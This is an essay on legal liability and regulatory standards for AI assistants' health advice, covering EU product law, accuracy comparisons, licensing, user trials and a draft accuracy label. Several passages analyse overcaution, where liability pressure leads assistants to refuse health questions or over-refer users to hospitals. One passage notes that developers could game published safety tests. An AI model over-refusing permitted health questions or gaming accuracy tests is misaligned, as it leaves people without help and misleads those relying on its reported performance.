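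The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive leaves unclear whether it covers a chatbot's health advice. Its recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A company that provides an AI assistant could compare its answers to that column, while an injured user could reply that the software generated the advice from her own data.

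A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and how its ability to learn affects safety. Companies can also be liable for defects caused by later updates under their control, and they can't use a contract to exclude liability to injured people.

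The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
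- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once she shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut these presumptions. Disclosure may matter most for probabilistic products, since a woman who became pregnant on a day the app marked green could ask how often such days were wrong. If the company's records matched its published error rate, her claim would probably fail. Without such records, the company would have a harder time showing that its error rate was acceptable.

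### Developers, doctors and over-cautious advice

Vaidya reports that doctors' groups want developers held responsible for generative AI devices. Their case is strong for consumer assistants, since no clinician sees the answer before the user acts on it. It is weaker if a doctor recommends an app without asking about a patient's irregular cycles, or ignores her when she says she changed her dose on a chatbot's advice. Courts can divide responsibility in such cases.

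Opponents of holding developers liable usually object that it would lead them to make their products too cautious to be useful. Pusateri warned that blaming chatbots could keep people from tools that help them. Winters requested that ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, but a refusal that broad could also prevent it from telling someone that chest pain is an emergency.

If a company pays for missed emergencies but never for needless visits, its own *H*, the harm of acting needlessly, is close to zero. The formula from the first section then puts its threshold close to zero too, so the company would save money by sending almost everyone to hospital.

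Commercial pressure counteracts the fear of lawsuits, because people stop using products that always tell them to see a doctor. Medical disclaimers had nearly disappeared from assistants' answers by 2025, so fear of lawsuits does not seem to have dominated until then. That may change. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care*, advises companies to treat the Winters suit as an early warning and to reassess how they disclose risks and direct people to care.

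Courts could reduce the pressure towards over-caution by not treating every missed emergency as proof of a defect. A company would then have a reasonable defence if it could show it had measured both missed emergencies and false alarms, and had chosen its threshold for the patient's benefit. Without such measurements, a jury would have little evidence besides the one case in which the assistant was wrong.

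## What standards could govern general-purpose assistants

A jury deciding whether an assistant's wrong answer was defective needs to know how often a good assistant would be wrong. American regulators have set legal limits on error for some glucose sensors. Nobody has set such limits for assistants, but researchers, doctors and government advisers have published several proposals.

### Five products compared

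| | Fertility app | Symptom checker | Glucose sensor | Glucose forecast | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Red or green day | Possible causes and urgency | Current glucose | Future glucose and warnings of lows | Prose on any subject |
| Known error | A wrong green day in about one of 29 cycles; about 7 in 100 users pregnant in a year | On average, 25.5% of test emergencies under-triaged | Newer sensors off by less than 10% on average | Night forecast misses 45% of nights with a low | Models wrong about level of care in 44% of cases, their users in at least 56% |
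| What the user sees | A colour | A list, often with likelihoods, and one level of urgency | A number and an arrow | A curve, and labels such as "Normal" | Text, rarely with a probability |
| Evidence before sale | US: a pregnancy study, with no pass mark | US: often none; EU: depends on class | US: minimum accuracy for integrated sensors | EU: outside review, with no minimum accuracy | None, unless the company gives it a medical purpose |
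| Monitoring | Reports of harm | Reports of harm, which are rare | Reports of harm, recalls | Reports of harm | The company decides |
| Who answers for harm | The company, though required warnings may block some claims | The company | The company; breaking the limits helps prove a defect | The company | Unsettled |

The known error figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the products. In all five cases, the company holds most of the data on mistakes, the screen leaves out much of the uncertainty, and a layperson decides alone what to do.

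The products differ most in how soon anyone learns that a prediction was wrong. A fingerstick can expose a bad glucose reading within minutes, and users can check a two-hour glucose forecast two hours later. If a fertility app wrongly marks a day as green, meaning not fertile, a positive pregnancy test may reveal the error a few weeks later. But someone who gets bad advice about how urgently to seek care and recovers at home may never find out. Monitoring after release therefore works worst for advice on urgency, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before release.

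Evidence on symptom checkers can't substitute for evidence on assistants. The four studies in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* all tested rule-based tools that didn't use machine learning. Users harmed by an assistant may also receive little compensation. The Medical Republic's *Who’s accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability to $100 and Google limits its liability to $500, though American courts may not enforce such limits when someone is injured.

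### The same rule for the same function

In Europe, a company can keep its assistant outside device regulation by disclaiming a medical purpose. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, propose reversing the burden of proof. If software processes "clinical-grade" health data and gives personalised health guidance, the law would presume a medical purpose unless the company showed otherwise. Alternatively, the European Commission could add such software to the high-risk list in the AI Act without changing device law.

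The argument for holding general-purpose assistants to the same standards as symptom checkers is that they often do the same job. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* reports that for 28 weeks in 2025, visitors to Symptomate's website could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. Both tools sorted users into the same five levels of urgency, from self-care to an ambulance. When a general-purpose assistant recommends one of those levels, its users need the same protection from its mistakes.

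The main objection is that users can ask an assistant anything. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as accepting that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing. A company might block health questions rather than comply with a separate rule for every medical function.

But regulators could limit the rule to advice that can quickly do serious harm, such as how urgently to seek care, how much of a drug to take, or whether unprotected sex is safe today. They could test the assistant on a sample of cases in each category, as medical exams do. The assistant could still explain a cholesterol test without review.

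The wording of the European proposal leaves a gap because it ties coverage to the type of data. It would cover a user who connects medical records, but perhaps not one who types that his chest hurts. A rule based on the advice the assistant gives would cover both.

Britain may also change which AI counts as a medical device. In September 2026, a national commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make clear when it covers AI. It also found that many makers declare their own software to be Class I, which leaves the risks poorly understood (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government had not yet responded when the commission published its report.

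### A licence like a clinician's

Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025 that medical AI should need a licence, as doctors do. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises the plan. To get one, an AI system would have to pass national board exams and then complete a supervised "residency" in approved health centres. The licence would cover specific functions and groups of patients. The developer would rerun updated benchmarks every year, and a public database would list any system that a board had disciplined.

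Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI should score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. The British commission recommends a related approach, in which new models first work under close supervision, like learner drivers (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)).

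A licence suits a product that has many skills and keeps changing, while device review works best for narrow tasks. But the Oxford trial showed that exam results are a poor predictor of how well people do with an assistant, and current models do so well on exam questions that a pass mark at the human median would probably exclude very few of them.

Supporters can reasonably argue that the residency is the main test for AI in a clinic, where clinicians review its cases and take over the difficult ones. Nobody does this at home. The policies that the AMA adopted in June 2026 have the same limitation, since they call for physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care.

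It is also unclear who would hold the licence when one company builds the model and another adapts it. An accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, raises this problem and questions whether regulators would have enough expertise. The FDA's proposal for competency tests also doesn't specify pass marks. Lenz notes that the proposal doesn't discuss how developers should derive the requirements those marks would depend on.

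The licensing plan's defined scope, yearly retesting and public record of failures would still work for consumer assistants without a supervisor.

### Mandatory trials with real users

Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with human users before companies release them for healthcare. Only such a test can measure what people do after reading an answer. Little of this evidence exists so far. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people trust and follow chatbots' advice relied largely on what participants said they intended to do.

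Critics can fairly object that the model may be obsolete before the trial ends. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, write that developers replace model families every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. Only 84 of the 11,628 publications they analysed on language models in medicine were randomised trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

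But most of that delay seems to come from the choice of model rather than the length of the trial. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other study designs, though this comparison included only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model.

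A company could run a trial when it substantially redesigns how its assistant questions and advises people, and use cheaper tests for smaller updates. The FDA accepted a similar approach in 2026, when it cleared a new Natural Cycles algorithm without another pregnancy study. Simulated users might help check the updates. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a way to test triage chatbots with simulated users based on the people who use the deployed products. Someone would first have to show that these simulated users predict real users' decisions better than the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did.

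Large trials are feasible. Researchers would need about 1,600 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 44% to 49% in correct decisions about care. Google ran *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* entirely online, through its health app, in under six months. Real emergencies are harder to study because they are rare, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough quickly. Following people up and having clinicians judge each case would be the expensive part.

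### Published error rates

The British commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information, including adverse incidents, about specific AI devices. In workshops for the commission, members of the public ranked accuracy as their top priority and said AI should not worsen care for any group. Publishing error rates by task and subgroup would address both concerns.

Companies could publish how often their chatbots give unsafe medical answers, as *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) does for four chatbots. In this physician-led study, each chatbot answered 222 questions of the kind patients ask. Claude's answers were unsafe 5% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Newer models have replaced these, but a difference of that size would matter to someone choosing a chatbot.

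Published rates can mislead if companies choose the test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the format of a test can greatly change the under-triage rate. A company could choose the format that made its assistant look best, or train the model on the test cases. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the format and keeping some cases secret. It should also require companies to report the exact version of the model tested, which was missing from half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues analysed.

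Comparing an assistant's performance across subgroups requires far more cases than existing tests contain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant misses 10% of emergencies in one group and 15% in another, a test would need roughly 700 different emergencies per group. Until tests are that large, a company should publish the uncertainty alongside its subgroup figures, so that readers don't mistake "no significant difference" for equal performance.

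### Advertising and consumer law alone

The last option is to rely on laws against misleading claims and unsafe products. This is roughly the current position for assistants that companies keep outside device law, and none of the health researchers above argue for leaving it unchanged. Its advantages are that the same laws cover every product, require no definition of medical advice, and let companies improve their models without waiting for approval.

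They also do little about wrong answers when no advertisement promised accuracy. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out that European consumer law mainly protects people's economic interests and doesn't require clinical testing before release. The EU's general product safety rules cover health risks, but nobody has yet developed standards for judging a chatbot against them.

Supporters could reply that legislators can tighten consumer law. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik suggest that making personalised health advice seem clinically reliable without adequate validation should count as a misleading practice. This would be useful because a company would need evidence before its assistant could give that impression. But courts and regulators would still need a testing standard to decide what counts as adequate validation.

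### The case against strict rules

Many people who ask an assistant about a symptom don't have a doctor to ask. Bergman describes rural clinics that have lost most or all of their physicians, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours. Others use AI to decide whether to see a doctor, which 41% of Americans who use AI for health information gave as a major reason in a KFF survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026). If a rule led companies to block such questions, people without a doctor would lose a source of advice and their access to care would be no better. They are also the least able to have a wrong answer corrected, as van Kolfschooten and Petročnik note, so accuracy is no less important when an assistant improves access.

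An assistant should therefore be compared with what people would do without it. By that comparison, the evidence on benefits is mixed. People using Google's structured assistant felt better prepared for appointments, and Ada's symptom checker improved people's decisions about care. But in the Oxford trial, chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up as usual. Blocking the older models in that trial from giving urgency advice would have done their users little harm, but blocking a tool as good as Ada would have made some decisions worse.

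Strict rules could also increase over-triage. If regulators punished only missed emergencies, companies would make their assistants send more people to hospital. Suppose a million people a week ask an assistant about complaints they could treat at home, and 5% of them make an appointment only because of its caution. That would be 50,000 needless appointments a week. A standard should therefore limit both missed emergencies and over-triage.

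Frequent updates are a smaller obstacle than they seem. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points to the FDA's change control plans, like the one Natural Cycles has for new wearables. An assistant's plan could allow any update that passed a fixed set of triage tests, which the company could run automatically before each release.

The most promising approach is a rule that covers only high-risk advice and requires published results from tests the company doesn't control, plus a user trial after each major redesign. People using the assistant would have to do at least as well as people without it, on both emergencies and minor complaints. This would leave most health questions unregulated and would not settle who pays for the trials, which a small company might be unable to afford.

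### A draft label for urgency advice

Contraceptive labels separate typical use from perfect use and warn groups at higher risk. A label for a general-purpose assistant could do the same. This draft uses ChatGPT Health because *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* provides some of the figures.

| Entry | Draft wording | Can current evidence fill it? |
|---|---|---|
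| Accuracy with users | "Of 100 people who used this assistant, __ chose the right level of care. Of 100 who looked things up as usual, __ did." | No. The Oxford trial tested other, older models |
| Accuracy of the model alone | "When researchers entered complete written cases, about 81 of 100 answers gave acceptable advice." | Yes, for an older version |
| Missed emergencies | "In 100 different emergencies, the assistant advised less than emergency care in __." | No. The study covered only six emergencies |
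| Needless referrals | "Of 100 answers about complaints suitable for home care, 65 advised seeing a doctor." | Partly. The test covered four complaints |
| Excluded groups | "We have not tested this advice for __. It is less accurate for __." | No. The results by race and gender were too imprecise |
| Test date | "Tested in January 2026 on a small version of GPT-5. You are now using __." | Yes |

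Accuracy measured with real users comes first because it is closest to what a user can expect, like a contraceptive's typical-use rate. People can use the comparison with ordinary searching to judge whether the assistant is worth consulting.

The missed-emergencies entry should stay blank for now. Writing "52 in 100" would be misleading because the underlying 51.6% is a share of repeated answers to two scenarios, although *CARE-Bench* cites it as a share of emergency vignettes. The company could fill the entry with a moderately larger test. If its assistant missed none of 60 different emergencies, the company could say with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 5 in 100 emergencies of the kind tested.

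The figure for needless referrals also needs a note because it includes even advice to see a doctor "in the next few weeks". A blank entry for excluded groups is useful. If infants were excluded, a parent asking about a baby would learn that nobody had tested the advice for them.

### An answer about chest pain

A label gives averages, but a man with chest pain needs advice about his own case. Suppose he writes that he has had a burning pain in the middle of his chest for half an hour, since dinner. The company has compared its predictions with outcomes and found that 3 in 100 people with such symptoms are having a heart attack. (This is the invented figure from the section on symptom checkers.) The assistant could reply:

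> Call 911 now, and don't drive yourself. Heartburn is the most likely cause, but about 3 in 100 people with symptoms like yours are having a heart attack, and that risk is too high to wait and see. Sweating, trouble breathing, or pain spreading to your arm or jaw would make a heart attack more likely, so tell the operator if you have any of these. You can't rule out a heart attack at home, so call even if the pain eases or someone tells you it's indigestion.

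The instruction comes first so that the user sees it even if he stops reading. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes "I feel dizzy". The assistant only needed to ask a question, but it put the question at the end of a long reply. "Call 911 now" is also clearer than "seek care today", which a user could take to mean an appointment that afternoon.

The answer gives the likelihood as a count out of a named group, because readers tend to take a word such as "unlikely" to mean a much higher chance than 3%. It also gives the most likely cause, because hiding it would be dishonest and he has probably thought of it already. He may then simply go with that cause, as one participant in the German interviews did, so the answer adds that 3 in 100 is too many. This is a value judgement as well as a medical one. At 3%, calling is worthwhile if missing a heart attack is more than about 32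 times as bad as a needless call.

The warning signs could raise the likelihood, but the advice is the same without them. If the answer said "call 911 if you are sweating", he might stay home because he wasn't sweating. A condition was useful in the earlier case of the woman with pain in her side, because a fever changed what she should do. Here the assistant also should not ask questions first, because no answer he could type would make it safe to wait.

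The last sentence is meant to prepare him for reassurance from other people. In a check by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, such reassurance made one model's advice less urgent, and it may sway users in the same way. There is no general disclaimer because "this is not medical advice" would contradict the instruction and give him a reason to ignore it.

If the company has not checked its predictions against outcomes, the assistant should leave out the number and say, "I can't give you a reliable number, but the chance of a heart attack is high enough that you should call now."
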